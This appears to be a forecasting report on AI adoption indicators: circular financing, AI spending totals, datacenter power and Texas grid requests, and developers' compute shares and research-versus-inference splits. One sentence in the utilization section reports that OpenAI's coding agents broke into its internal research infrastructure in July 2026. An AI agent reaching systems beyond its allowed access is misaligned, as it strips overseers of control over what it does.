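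AI developers' orders from some smaller suppliers far exceed anything those suppliers have built so far. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the ratio of the developers' largest commitments to the supplier's annual revenue at 9.9 for Oracle and 3,133 for Nscale, a newer cloud company. Such a contract shows what the customer hopes to use, but the supplier has little record of delivering at that scale.

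An order backlog becomes revenue only if customers can pay, so investors watch OpenAI's finances. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%. But the gap came from different definitions of revenue. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to compare the two companies.

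### One investment in several indicators

In circular financing, a supplier provides money that its customer uses to buy the supplier's products, directly or through another company. For example, a chip designer might invest $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer would use the money to rent computing for four years from a cloud company, which would borrow $7 billion to build the datacenter and spend $5 billion of the loan on the designer's chips.

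| Event | Indicator that rises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The chip designer buys shares in the developer | Investment in AI companies | $10 billion |
| The developer signs the rental contract | Order backlog | $10 billion |
| The cloud company builds the datacenter | Capex | $7 billion |
| The cloud company buys chips, as part of that capex | Chip revenue | $5 billion |
| The developer pays its rent | Cloud revenue | $10 billion over four years |

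The entries add up to $42 billion, but only $10 billion of new investment and $7 billion of loans entered the chain, and the cloud company can repay the loans from the rent. Investment, backlog, capex and chip sales all rise because of one decision, before any end user has paid for anything. A forecaster may mistake these increases for four independent pieces of evidence.

The usual reply is that suppliers often finance their customers, and that this can serve real demand. In the example, the $5 billion buys real chips, about 135,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells at $37,000 each. If the developer can earn $3 billion a year from users with that capacity, it can cover its rent of $2.5 billion a year, and it needed the investment only until those sales began. If it earns $500 million a year, investors are paying most of the rent, and the developer will probably not renew the contract when their money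 runs out. The circular payments look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how much users pay the developer.

Microsoft, for example, partly owns its customer OpenAI. It holds about 27% of the company and had provided $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026). OpenAI accounted for more than twice that much of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2026, so most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. OpenAI's own sales, at nearly $50 billion a year, also exceeded the roughly $40 billion a year it was bringing Microsoft in the third quarter. This counts against the idea that Microsoft is mostly paying itself, though it doesn't show that users cover OpenAI's whole computing bill, because OpenAI also has other suppliers and a large staff to pay.

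Some caution is still warranted because Microsoft can record revenue before OpenAI pays, and the amount OpenAI owed it rose from $6 billion in June to $7.2 billion in September. A supplier's profits can also rise with the value of its customers. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* reports that Microsoft recorded gains of $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the quarter to June. If investors lost confidence in AI, these financial ties would reduce a supplier's profits and orders together.

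The Bank of England has raised a similar concern about the way AI companies finance one another. If trouble at one developer can reduce spending at several companies at once, the indicators could all fall together as well as rise together. The warning is about financial stability and doesn't imply that demand for AI isn't real.

### Why totals for AI spending differ forty-fold

Published estimates of AI spending in 2025 range from $37 billion to $1,478 billion. The lowest comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the two highest come from the market research firms IDC and Gartner. Dubach compared these estimates with his own total of the AI revenue of 68 vendors and tried to explain each difference.

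| Estimate | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | What US businesses knowingly spend on generative AI, from a survey of 495 decision-makers |
| Dubach's vendor sum | $100–135 billion | Vendors' annualized AI revenue worldwide, with estimated overlaps removed |
| IDC | $307 billion | AI software, services and bundled hardware for businesses |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | AI services, software, servers and chips, plus the full price of phones and PCs with AI features |

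Devices account for the largest part of the gap between Gartner's and IDC's totals. A $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Gartner's figure includes $389 billion of such phones and PCs, but only $14 billion for generative AI models. To reach IDC's total, Dubach also removes servers sold on their own, as well as services and software that IDC does not count. The deductions he lists for this step come to about $1,089 billion of the $1,171 billion gap, leaving around $80 billion unexplained.

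Most of the gap between IDC's $307 billion and the $123 billion midpoint for vendors is resellers' margins and consultants' fees. When a business pays a consultant to install an AI product, the fee is spending on AI, but it doesn't go to the product's vendor.

The vendor sum can count the same spending more than once, because AI companies sell to one another. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, the server maker sells machines to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents them to an AI developer. In Dubach's figures, server makers such as Dell report about $73 billion of AI revenue a year, but about $7 billion remains after he removes the chips inside the machines and a few other items. Including chip designers would raise the vendor sum from about $131 billion to $386 billion.

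Dubach then counts only revenue that companies have reported in filings or executives have stated in dollars, which leaves $63 billion on his narrower definition. Removing sales outside the United States and sales of older kinds of AI brings that close to Menlo's $37 billion. He concedes that the match is partly coincidence. The periods also differ, since the vendor figures extrapolate from the pace of sales up to early 2026 and Menlo's survey covers 2025.

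Even the $63 billion may overstate what ordinary businesses buy. It includes $26 billion for Microsoft, which is the company's $37 billion in AI revenue minus $11 billion that Dubach subtracted because OpenAI also counts those sales. If OpenAI accounted for 70% of the $37 billion, other customers bought only about $11 billion from Microsoft, and the total would fall to roughly $48 billion.

Gartner's total is hard to accept as a measure of AI's diffusion because it covers everything people pay for products with AI in them. Someone who replaces a broken phone adds its full price to the total even if they never use the AI features, and Gartner's own analyst says buyers don't specifically choose those features. Dubach nevertheless recommends the total for judging whether AI is changing the economy, because it is so broad. Menlo's survey comes closer to measuring deliberate adoption, but it covers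 only one country and can't distinguish many firms spending a little from a few spending a lot.

### Datacenter investment as a share of GDP

National statistics offer another way to add up the spending without counting the same chip more than once. GDP data record investment when a business buys equipment or pays for construction, and leave out the earlier sales of parts.

No official US series covers all datacenter investment, so Epoch AI combines figures for construction, computers and networking equipment. The Census Bureau publishes spending on datacenter construction. For computers, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP and attributes any spending above that trend to AI. It estimates spending on networking equipment from suppliers' sales and market shares, assuming that 70% of the world total is in the United States. The trend is the weakest part of the method.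 The estimate will be too low if businesses cut back on other computers to pay for AI, and too high if they bought more of them for unrelated reasons.

Dividing this investment by GDP shows how large the building boom is compared with the economy, but not how much it adds to the economy. GDP measures production inside the country:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

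Suppose a company in an economy with a GDP of $1,000 billion spends $10 billion on a datacenter, including $8 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, or 1% of GDP. Imports rise by $8 billion, so the project adds only $2 billion to GDP, or 0.2%. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes servers that another country produced, so the subtraction doesn't mean that imports shrink the economy.

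The correction for imports is large for AI. Epoch AI finds that US investment in computers since mid-2023 has closely followed net imports of AI chips and related equipment. Counting the investment without subtracting the imports would credit the United States with a great deal of production that took place in Asia.

Both versions measure where companies build, but a datacenter in Texas can serve users in Brazil. Investment can therefore rise in the United States while AI use grows faster somewhere else.

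## What does datacenter electricity demand show?

Electricity use is a closer measure of actual computing than capital spending or any other dollar figure, because chips can't compute without power. But many of the electricity figures in the news describe power that nobody has drawn yet, including power that developers have requested for datacenters that may never be built.

The table lists four measures that people often confuse, starting with the one closest to computing.

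| Measure | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Metered consumption | Electricity that datacenters used over a month or year | Includes ordinary computing as well as AI |
| Installed power capacity | The most that finished datacenters can draw at one moment | Sites rarely run at full load |
| Capacity under construction | The same maximum, for sites that builders have started | Sites open late and fill up over several years |
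| Interconnection requests | The maximum that developers have asked to connect to the grid | Developers never build many of the projects |

Requests for power can give forecasters years of notice before a datacenter opens, but they are weaker evidence than meter readings, which show computing that has already happened.

### How much electricity do datacenters use?

Datacenters used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026). In the United States, which has an unusually high concentration of AI datacenters, the share was about 4.4% in 2023. The world uses roughly 28,000 terawatt-hours a year and the United States roughly 4,000, so datacenters used about 420 terawatt-hours worldwide and 176 in the United States. That is an average draw of 48 gigawatts worldwide and 20 gigawatts in the United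 States.

These totals are estimates, because no statistical office adds up meter readings from all datacenters. Utilities usually report their sales by broad class of customer, such as commercial or industrial. Analysts, including those at the International Energy Agency and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, instead build their estimates from equipment. They multiply the number of servers in use by the power each one draws, then add the electricity used by storage, networking and cooling. The number of servers comes largely from shipment data, so if estimated consumption and chip sales rise together, that may be partly because both rely on similar data.

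AI's share is harder to estimate because the same building can hold AI chips and ordinary servers, but the chip figures allow a rough calculation. Between 12 and 16 million H100e were probably running at the end of 2025. If other owners got as much computing capacity from each gigawatt as OpenAI did (about 0.9 million H100e), those chips needed 13 to 18 gigawatts. At 60% to 80% of full load, they would use 70 to 125 terawatt-hours a year, or 17% to 30% of what all datacenters used in 2024. Their share of late-2025 consumption would be lower because the total had grown by then. But if OpenAI's chips were newer than average, the estimate is too low, because other owners needed more power for the same capacity.

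AI accounts for a minority of datacenter electricity use, so even fast growth in AI can look modest in the consumption data. If AI's share is a fifth and its use doubles in a year while all other use stays flat, the total rises by only 20%.

### From power to compute

Among the leading AI developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of power. Epoch AI has estimated that capacity in H100 equivalents for each year.

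| End of year | Power | Estimated compute | Compute per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 0.52 million H100e |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 0.64 million H100e |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 0.92 million H100e |

Power rose about 9.5-fold in two years and estimated compute about 17-fold. The difference is the improvement in what each gigawatt can support:

growth in compute = growth in power × growth in compute per gigawatt

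17 ≈ 9.5 × 1.8

The improvement comes mostly from newer chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and the rest of the datacenter's load doubles that to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt can support about 0.7 million H100e. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system is rated at about 1,200 watts and needs 2.4 kilowatts in total, but it counts as 2.5 H100e, so a gigawatt can support just over 1 million H100e. OpenAI's figure for 2025 is between these two, as it would be for a mix of both chips. Its figure for 2023 is below both, which suggests that many of its chips then were older than the H100.

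Converting power to compute at a fixed rate will therefore underestimate compute by more each year. Applying the 2023 rate to OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would give about 980,000 H100e, 44% below Epoch AI's estimate.

The 17-fold figure is uncertain. OpenAI's 0.2 gigawatts could be rounded from any value between 0.15 and 0.25, so its power may have grown between about 7-fold and 13-fold. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Epoch AI also derives the compute partly from the power disclosures, so the two columns are not independent measurements. The size of the rise in compute per gigawatt depends heavily on what Epoch AI assumes about OpenAI's mix of chips, but the direction is hard to doubt because the chips' ratings imply it.

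### From capacity to energy used

Converting a site's capacity into the energy it uses requires the load factor, which is its average draw as a share of the maximum:

energy used = power capacity × hours × load factor

A 100-megawatt datacenter with a load factor of 70% uses about 613 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year (100 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.7). Some of that runs cooling equipment or is lost in voltage conversion. The industry measures this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. With a PUE of 1.25, about 490 of the 613 gigawatt-hours reach the computers. If better cooling lowered the PUE to 1.1, the computers could receive about 557 gigawatt-hours, or 14% more, with no change in the site's metered electricity use.

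Metered consumption can also rise without new construction. If the load factor of existing sites goes from 50% to 65%, their electricity use rises by 30%. The extra load could come from more customers, a large training run or a hot summer that increases the need for cooling.

Two accurate figures for datacenter power can seem contradictory if one measures capacity and the other average use. BNN Bloomberg's *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that large electricity users have requested more than 700 gigawatts across parts of the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South. It describes this as more than ten times industry estimates of current US datacenter power use, which implies that those estimates are below 70 gigawatts. They could still be far above the average draw of 20 gigawatts in 2023. Three years of growth explain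 part of any gap, but some estimates may also count datacenters' maximum draw, which is always higher than their average.

### 474 gigawatts of requests in Texas

Texas has the best-documented gap between requests and running datacenters. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, had about 48 gigawatts of requests from large electricity users in 2023. By December 2025 it had 226 gigawatts (Wang (2025), *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). ERCOT's chief executive told state senators that the total had reached 410 gigawatts in late March 2026 (Vegas (2026), *ERCOT Update*). A later presentation of the same title gave 474 gigawatts for June (Vegas (2026), *ERCOT Update*). That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served.

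Datacenters account for about 90% of the June total, or roughly 427 gigawatts. News coverage often attributes the whole total to datacenters, as Stanciuc (2026) does in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*. Wang reports that in December datacenters made up 73% of the requests and cryptocurrency mines 9%, and that most of the rest came from hydrogen production and industry. Unless ERCOT has changed its categories, datacenter requests therefore rose from about 165 to 427 gigawatts in half a year.

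The cost alone makes it unlikely that developers will build most of these 427 gigawatts soon. A planned 1.8-gigawatt datacenter in Illinois would cost $20 billion (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects ComEd’s cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract*). At the same price per gigawatt, 427 gigawatts would cost about $4.7 trillion, almost seven times what the largest technology companies plan to spend on AI datacenters in 2026. The $20 billion probably leaves out most of the chips, and filling a site of that size with Blackwell chips would add about $28 billion.

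ERCOT records from April 2026, reported in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, show that most of the projects were at an early stage. Requests totaled 445.8 gigawatts at the time.

| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power but not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
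| Observed drawing power | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Even the 5.9 gigawatts overstates what these users draw at any one time. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), the total is the sum of each project's highest recorded demand, although these peaks occurred at different times. The total also includes large users other than datacenters.

In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a new process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies eligible projects of 75 megawatts or more together. Vegas reported that by late July about 205 gigawatts had met the preliminary conditions. Another 274 gigawatts, spread over 315 projects, had no qualifying study, and 20 gigawatts lacked a technical model of how the site would behave on the grid. Well over half the requested capacity was therefore removed before anyone checked the documents in detail. About 65 gigawatts had so far qualified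 for the more advanced of the two categories.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit every datacenter in the connection process before any could move forward. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), developers must disclose who owns each project, how much public money it receives, where its power and water will come from, and how it will limit harm to its neighbors. ERCOT stopped giving datacenters and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more permission to start drawing power. Sites between 25 and 75 megawatts can still connect. In April, 157 such projects totaled 8.8 gigawatts.

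The pause affected some projects that were nearly ready. ERCOT (2026) identified 17 sites that needed only its final approval to connect by the end of the year. Their combined demand would peak at 6.6 gigawatts after five years. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. BloombergNEF's estimate of the delayed load is much larger, presumably because it includes projects at earlier stages.

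On September 3, ERCOT told local utilities which projects it had provisionally included, subject to conditions such as passing the audit (ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026)). It was still revising its questions to developers in mid-October, according to its *Large Load Integration* page. About 300 projects are under review, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT is due to file its findings on December 10, 2026, a week before regulators meet. It will disqualify projects that fail the checks or don't respond, so the audit should give the first documented count of how many advanced requests were real. The results of the Batch Zero study are due in April 2027.

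### Why developers file several requests for one project

Until recently, a company could join the Texas queue by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A developer that wants one datacenter can apply at several sites, wait to see which utility can supply power first, and drop the rest. Stanciuc notes that applying early also makes sense for serious developers, because a place in the queue can decide who gets connected first. A company that waits until it has financing may be behind a speculator who applied two years earlier. Landowners have also applied, because a grid connection raises a site's value.

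If a developer wants one 1-gigawatt datacenter and applies for power in five places, the queues grow by 5 gigawatts while demand grows by only 1. When the applications go to different utilities, no single utility can see the duplication, which makes the total hard to correct. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that experts suspect duplicate requests but have not counted them. A 2025 Texas law requires large users to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but a developer can also apply in other states, such as Ohio or Illinois.

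In March 2026 Texas regulators proposed a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, of which an early-stage applicant could get back only 20%. Dropping the four unwanted sites would then cost the developer $160 million. That would probably deter speculators who never had the money to build. A large technology company might still pay, because $160 million is under 2% of the roughly $11 billion that a gigawatt of datacenter costs without its chips, and a delay of several months could cost it more.

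Figures from Exelon, a Chicago-based utility, provide some evidence of what such payments filter out. Exelon keeps a separate total for datacenter projects that it considers highly probable. Utility Dive's *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%* (2026) reports that this total had fallen to 11 gigawatts by late July, which implies that it had been about 18. According to Stanciuc, the fall followed stricter requirements for collateral, the money or guarantees that a developer must put up in advance. Exelon had already judged these projects likely to go ahead, so the share of doubtful projects among ordinary requests is probably higher.

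The earlier terms could be loose. A $1 letter of credit guaranteed the $20 billion Illinois site's contract with ComEd, an Exelon utility. ComEd tried to cancel the contract, but Howland reports that federal regulators rejected the cancellation in September. A signed contract can therefore be as weak a signal as a request if the developer loses nothing by walking away.

Some of the projects lost in the 40% drop may have been genuine. A small developer may have had a real customer but too little cash for the collateral, and others may have moved to a utility with easier terms. Nobody has published what happened to the projects that left. The 40% figure also comes from one company, Exelon, and mainly one state, so applying the same discount to Texas would be a guess.

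Other utilities have lowered their expectations too. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of extra generation to serve new datacenters. After utilities cut their forecasts for large users, that purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts, analysts told Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That would be a cut of about 90%, but expected demand fell by far less. The purchase is meant to cover the shortfall between demand and supply, and because both are much larger than the shortfall, a small change in either can remove most of it. For example, if PJM expected demand of 160 gigawatts and supply of 153, cutting the demand forecast by 4% would remove about 90% of the shortfall.

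Stricter rules also make the series harder to use as an indicator. When a utility introduces a deposit, its pipeline can fall by 40% in a quarter even as demand for AI grows. ERCOT's official forecasts will have a similar break, because after 2026 they will include only large users that have signed a connection agreement meeting the state's new standards. A forecaster comparing 2026 with 2027 would mostly be measuring the change in the rules.

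### When electricity use understates demand

Although the queues are inflated, datacenters' electricity use has grown quickly. Koomey warns that analysts have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades, as some did in 1999, but the same guide puts datacenters' share of US electricity at about 2% in 2020 and 4.4% in 2023. If national consumption was roughly flat, their use grew by about 30% a year, a rate few large users of electricity match. Chatbots can explain only part of that rise, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022.

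Grid data also miss some of the electricity that datacenters use. A growing number of developers plan to generate power on site, often because they can't get a large enough grid connection. ERCOT has a form for projects that combine a large load with generation and limit what they take from the grid. If a datacenter draws 500 megawatts and its own gas turbines supply 400, the grid meter records only 100. If more datacenters supply themselves, utility sales will increasingly understate the growth in computing. Estimates built from equipment avoid this problem because they count servers wherever the power comes from.

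Requests that developers never meant to carry out can also delay datacenters that have customers waiting. Under the old Texas process, ERCOT studied projects one at a time, and a new request in the same part of the grid could make earlier studies invalid. Vegas describes repeated studies that could delay projects by years. Oncor, a Texas utility, had a pipeline of nearly 300 gigawatts in August 2026 (Penrod 2026, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*), which is more than any utility could study at once.

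The Texas pause will probably produce its own false signal. The 17 sites waiting for final approval could eventually draw 6.6 gigawatts, more than all the large users ERCOT had observed running in April combined. If electricity use by Texas datacenters grows slowly in the last months of 2026, a forecaster who looks only at that figure may conclude that demand for AI has weakened, even though the governor's order would be enough to explain the slow growth. Chip rental prices can help distinguish weak demand from limited power. If companies want more computing than the grid can power, rents should rise while electricity use stays flat, whereas weak demand should push rents down.

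## How much of the world's AI compute serves users?

"Compute share" can mean the share of AI chips that a company owns, the share it uses, or the share that runs finished models for people outside the company. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owned very few AI chips and rented about 11% of the world's operating total. It probably used about half of that, or 5% of the total, to serve customers, and only this figure bears directly on the spread of AI.

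Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of the chips that Google had running. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 was installed in the United States and about 10% in China. Chips in either country can serve users abroad, so these percentages are a poor guide to where the users are.

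### What the leading developers use

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. It later published an estimate for each of the five. The last column of the table assumes that the equivalent of 16 million H100 chips (H100e) were running.

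| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million H100e | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

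The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. If chips take two quarters to enter service instead of one, only about 12 million H100e were running, and the five developers' share rises to about 47%. The longer delay also lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which are calculated from the chips their parent companies own. The five developers' share is therefore probably less than half, but the margin could be small. With the longer delay, OpenAI and Anthropic's joint share would be about 24%, above the range Epoch AI gave in May.

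OpenAI's figure is one of the most reliable because it is based on the company's own power disclosures. Epoch AI checked it by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, by typical rental prices. That method gave 1.64 million H100e, only 6% lower. For the end of 2024, the two methods differed more, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. It may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it probably paid less per unit of compute because it relied heavily on Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips. Epoch AI also estimates that a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held 470,000 H100e, so a total above 1 million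 is plausible.

For DeepMind, Epoch AI had to estimate how Google divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part of it at 35%. It puts DeepMind's part of the other half at 57%:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents running, 46% of which is roughly 1.6 million. Only the even split comes from Google. Epoch AI says the two percentages for DeepMind involve "significant guesswork". Its estimate for Meta depends on a similar judgment that the AI lab uses about half of Meta's running chips, with a range from 33% to 81%. Some of the evidence is an off-hand remark on a podcast.

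### Recommendation systems, cloud customers and everyone else

If the five developers used 38% of operating compute, nearly 10 million H100e were used for something else. Epoch AI's figures imply that Meta used about 0.8 million of them mainly to choose which posts and advertisements people see. About 1.8 million were Google's chips outside DeepMind. Google used some for products such as advertising, translation and maps, and rented others to cloud customers. Those customers included Anthropic, so the table already counts part of the 1.8 million.

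That leaves at least 7 million H100e, more than the five developers used together. Epoch AI doesn't try to break this remainder down, but it suggests that smaller language model developers and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download, use some of it. Other likely uses are image and video generation, biology and robotics.

The totals depend heavily on whether recommendation systems count as AI diffusion, which is a matter of definition. Billions of people see posts that these systems have chosen, but few would tell a survey that they use AI because of this. Recommendation systems were also widespread long before chatbots. When Meta adds chips to improve them, it may sell more advertising without reaching anyone new. A forecaster who wants to predict survey results should probably leave recommendation systems out.

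A hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented chips is the kind of user that adoption surveys are meant to count, but its compute falls outside the five developers' total. The developers' share of compute therefore doesn't measure how much compute serves users, even before subtracting the compute they use for research.

The leading developers' share also seems to be rising. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Over those five years, compute for everyone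 else would grow only about 2.2-fold a year. Growth in the world total would then understate growth at the leading developers and overstate it everywhere else.

### Research and inference

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research (including training) and inference for its products. In 2024, research took the larger share, and most of the research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

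A change in the split between research and serving users can make total compute a misleading indicator. Suppose research took two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and half at the end of 2025. Total compute grew 4.5-fold over the year. Compute for users would have grown nearly sevenfold, from about 0.13 million to 0.87 million H100e, and research compute 3.4-fold. A forecaster who assumed that compute for users grew as fast as the total would have underestimated it by about a third at the end of 2025.

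The relationship is simple:

compute serving users = operating compute × share spent on inference for outside users

The next table applies it to an imaginary developer that starts with 100 units of compute.

| | Total | Research | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total doubles, service stays flat | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Total stays flat, service doubles | 100 | 20 | 80 |

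Neither change could last long. A developer that nearly triples its research while its service to users stays flat needs investors to cover the difference, and one that cuts its research by two-thirds will probably fall behind its competitors. Research and service therefore tend to grow together over several years. But forecasters mostly use leading indicators to look a few quarters ahead, and the split between research and service can change a lot in that time.

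Less is known about the other developers. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a more recent six-month total from the company's stock-market filing, which reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the same period. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, revenue was 2.08 times this expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A large new training run would also have lowered the ratio, because the expense covers more than serving customers. We therefore can't tell from the filing's totals how Anthropic divides its compute.

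As a rough estimate, if the other four developers divided their compute as OpenAI did, the five together used about 3 million H100e to serve outside users, or 19% of the world's operating compute. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which could add up to 0.4 million H100e. At the other extreme, if all the compute outside the five developers also served users, including people who scroll through recommended posts, the share would be about 80%. The plausible range is therefore about a fifth to four-fifths, and nearly all of the uncertainty is about compute that the leading developers don't use.

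### When AI developers are their own users

AI developers also run finished models for their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, to write code and run experiments. Their use is growing faster than that of OpenAI's other teams. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that rate on the value of the researchers' use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The heaviest users get through more than $7,000 of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026).

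If 1,000 people each used $7,000 of tokens every day, the total would be about $2.6 billion a year. That is around 5% of OpenAI's sales of nearly $50 billion, so internal use is probably still small compared with what customers buy. But four more monthly doublings would bring the total to $41 billion a year. OpenAI probably doesn't have enough compute to sustain that growth for long, though even part of it would use a noticeable share of the company's chips.

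An AI company's internal use of its own models is also inference, and it needs the same kinds of chips and as much power as answering a customer's request. A count of all the tokens that OpenAI's models produce would rise in the same way whether the requests came from 1,000 researchers in one company or from 100,000 accountants in 5,000 firms, but only the accountants' use would mean that AI had spread through the economy.

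OpenAI's own use of AI is part of the economy, but OpenAI already counts as an adopter, so heavier use there only makes use more intense at one company. Internal agents may also help OpenAI build better products that more people want, but that effect would come later and would then appear in the figures for outside use.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a metric that would separate the two kinds of inference. Each leading developer would report how much computing it spent on seven activities:

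- three stages of training (pre-training, mid-training and post-training)
- evaluation
- experiments
- internal inference, such as coding and research agents
- external deployment, which serves outside users

The metric is meant to track how far AI has automated AI research. If internal inference grows much faster than external deployment, automation is a likely cause, but if both grow, the company may just be getting bigger. For forecasting the spread of AI, the useful number is external deployment, which is the total minus the other six categories.

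Chan and colleagues consider the metric fairly practical because developers already track their compute closely to control costs. Classifying the compute is harder, so they suggest software that labels each job on a computing cluster and a second program that sorts the logs of internal agents. Some jobs would still be hard to classify. For example, a model that generates artificial training data is running inference, but for the purpose of training. If one developer counts this work as post-training and another counts it as internal inference, their figures won't be comparable.

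A bigger drawback for measuring diffusion is that the metric covers only leading developers, who probably used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. It would not count, for example, a hospital running an open-weight model.

### Busy and idle chips

A chip installed and assigned to serving users may still be idle. Epoch AI doesn't estimate utilization, the share of available computing capacity that is doing work. Its figures for compute "used" by each developer include any rented chips that are idle.

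Some idle time is normal because demand for a chatbot varies over the day. If a service has just enough chips for its busiest hour and average demand is 60% of that peak, 40% of its capacity is idle on average. A developer can run research jobs on the idle chips at night. The same chip then serves users for part of the day and trains models for the rest, so an accurate split between the two uses has to count chip-hours instead of chips.

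Research capacity can also suddenly go idle. In July 2026 OpenAI's coding agents broke into its internal research infrastructure. The News International reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a method of training models through trial and error, for two weeks and cut one class of chip allocation by 59%. The affected chips may have stood idle or moved to other work, and chip sales and capital spending would look the same in either case.

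The rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests that few chips were idle for long, since an owner with spare capacity could have rented it out at a good price. But this evidence is indirect, and a customer with a take-or-pay contract may keep unused capacity in reserve, especially during a shortage.

Higher utilization can raise AI use without any new chips. Going from 50% to 75% would increase the work done by half, and even 100%, which no real datacenter could sustain, would only double it. A stock of chips that triples every year doubles in less than eight months, so changes in utilization matter much more to a two-quarter forecast than to a five-year one.

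### Which disclosures would settle the split?

The most useful missing number is how many chip-hours each leading developer uses per quarter to serve outside users, excluding internal agents. Google and Meta would also need to report how much compute goes to their AI labs and how much to advertising and other products. Google has said that about half of its compute goes to its cloud business, but it's unclear whether it measured that share in dollars, power or computing speed.

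Cloud companies have the information about most of the rest. They could report how many chip-hours they sell to AI developers and to other customers, and separately how much compute they use to run models on customers' behalf. To show utilization, they would need to publish the share of available chip-hours that were in use.

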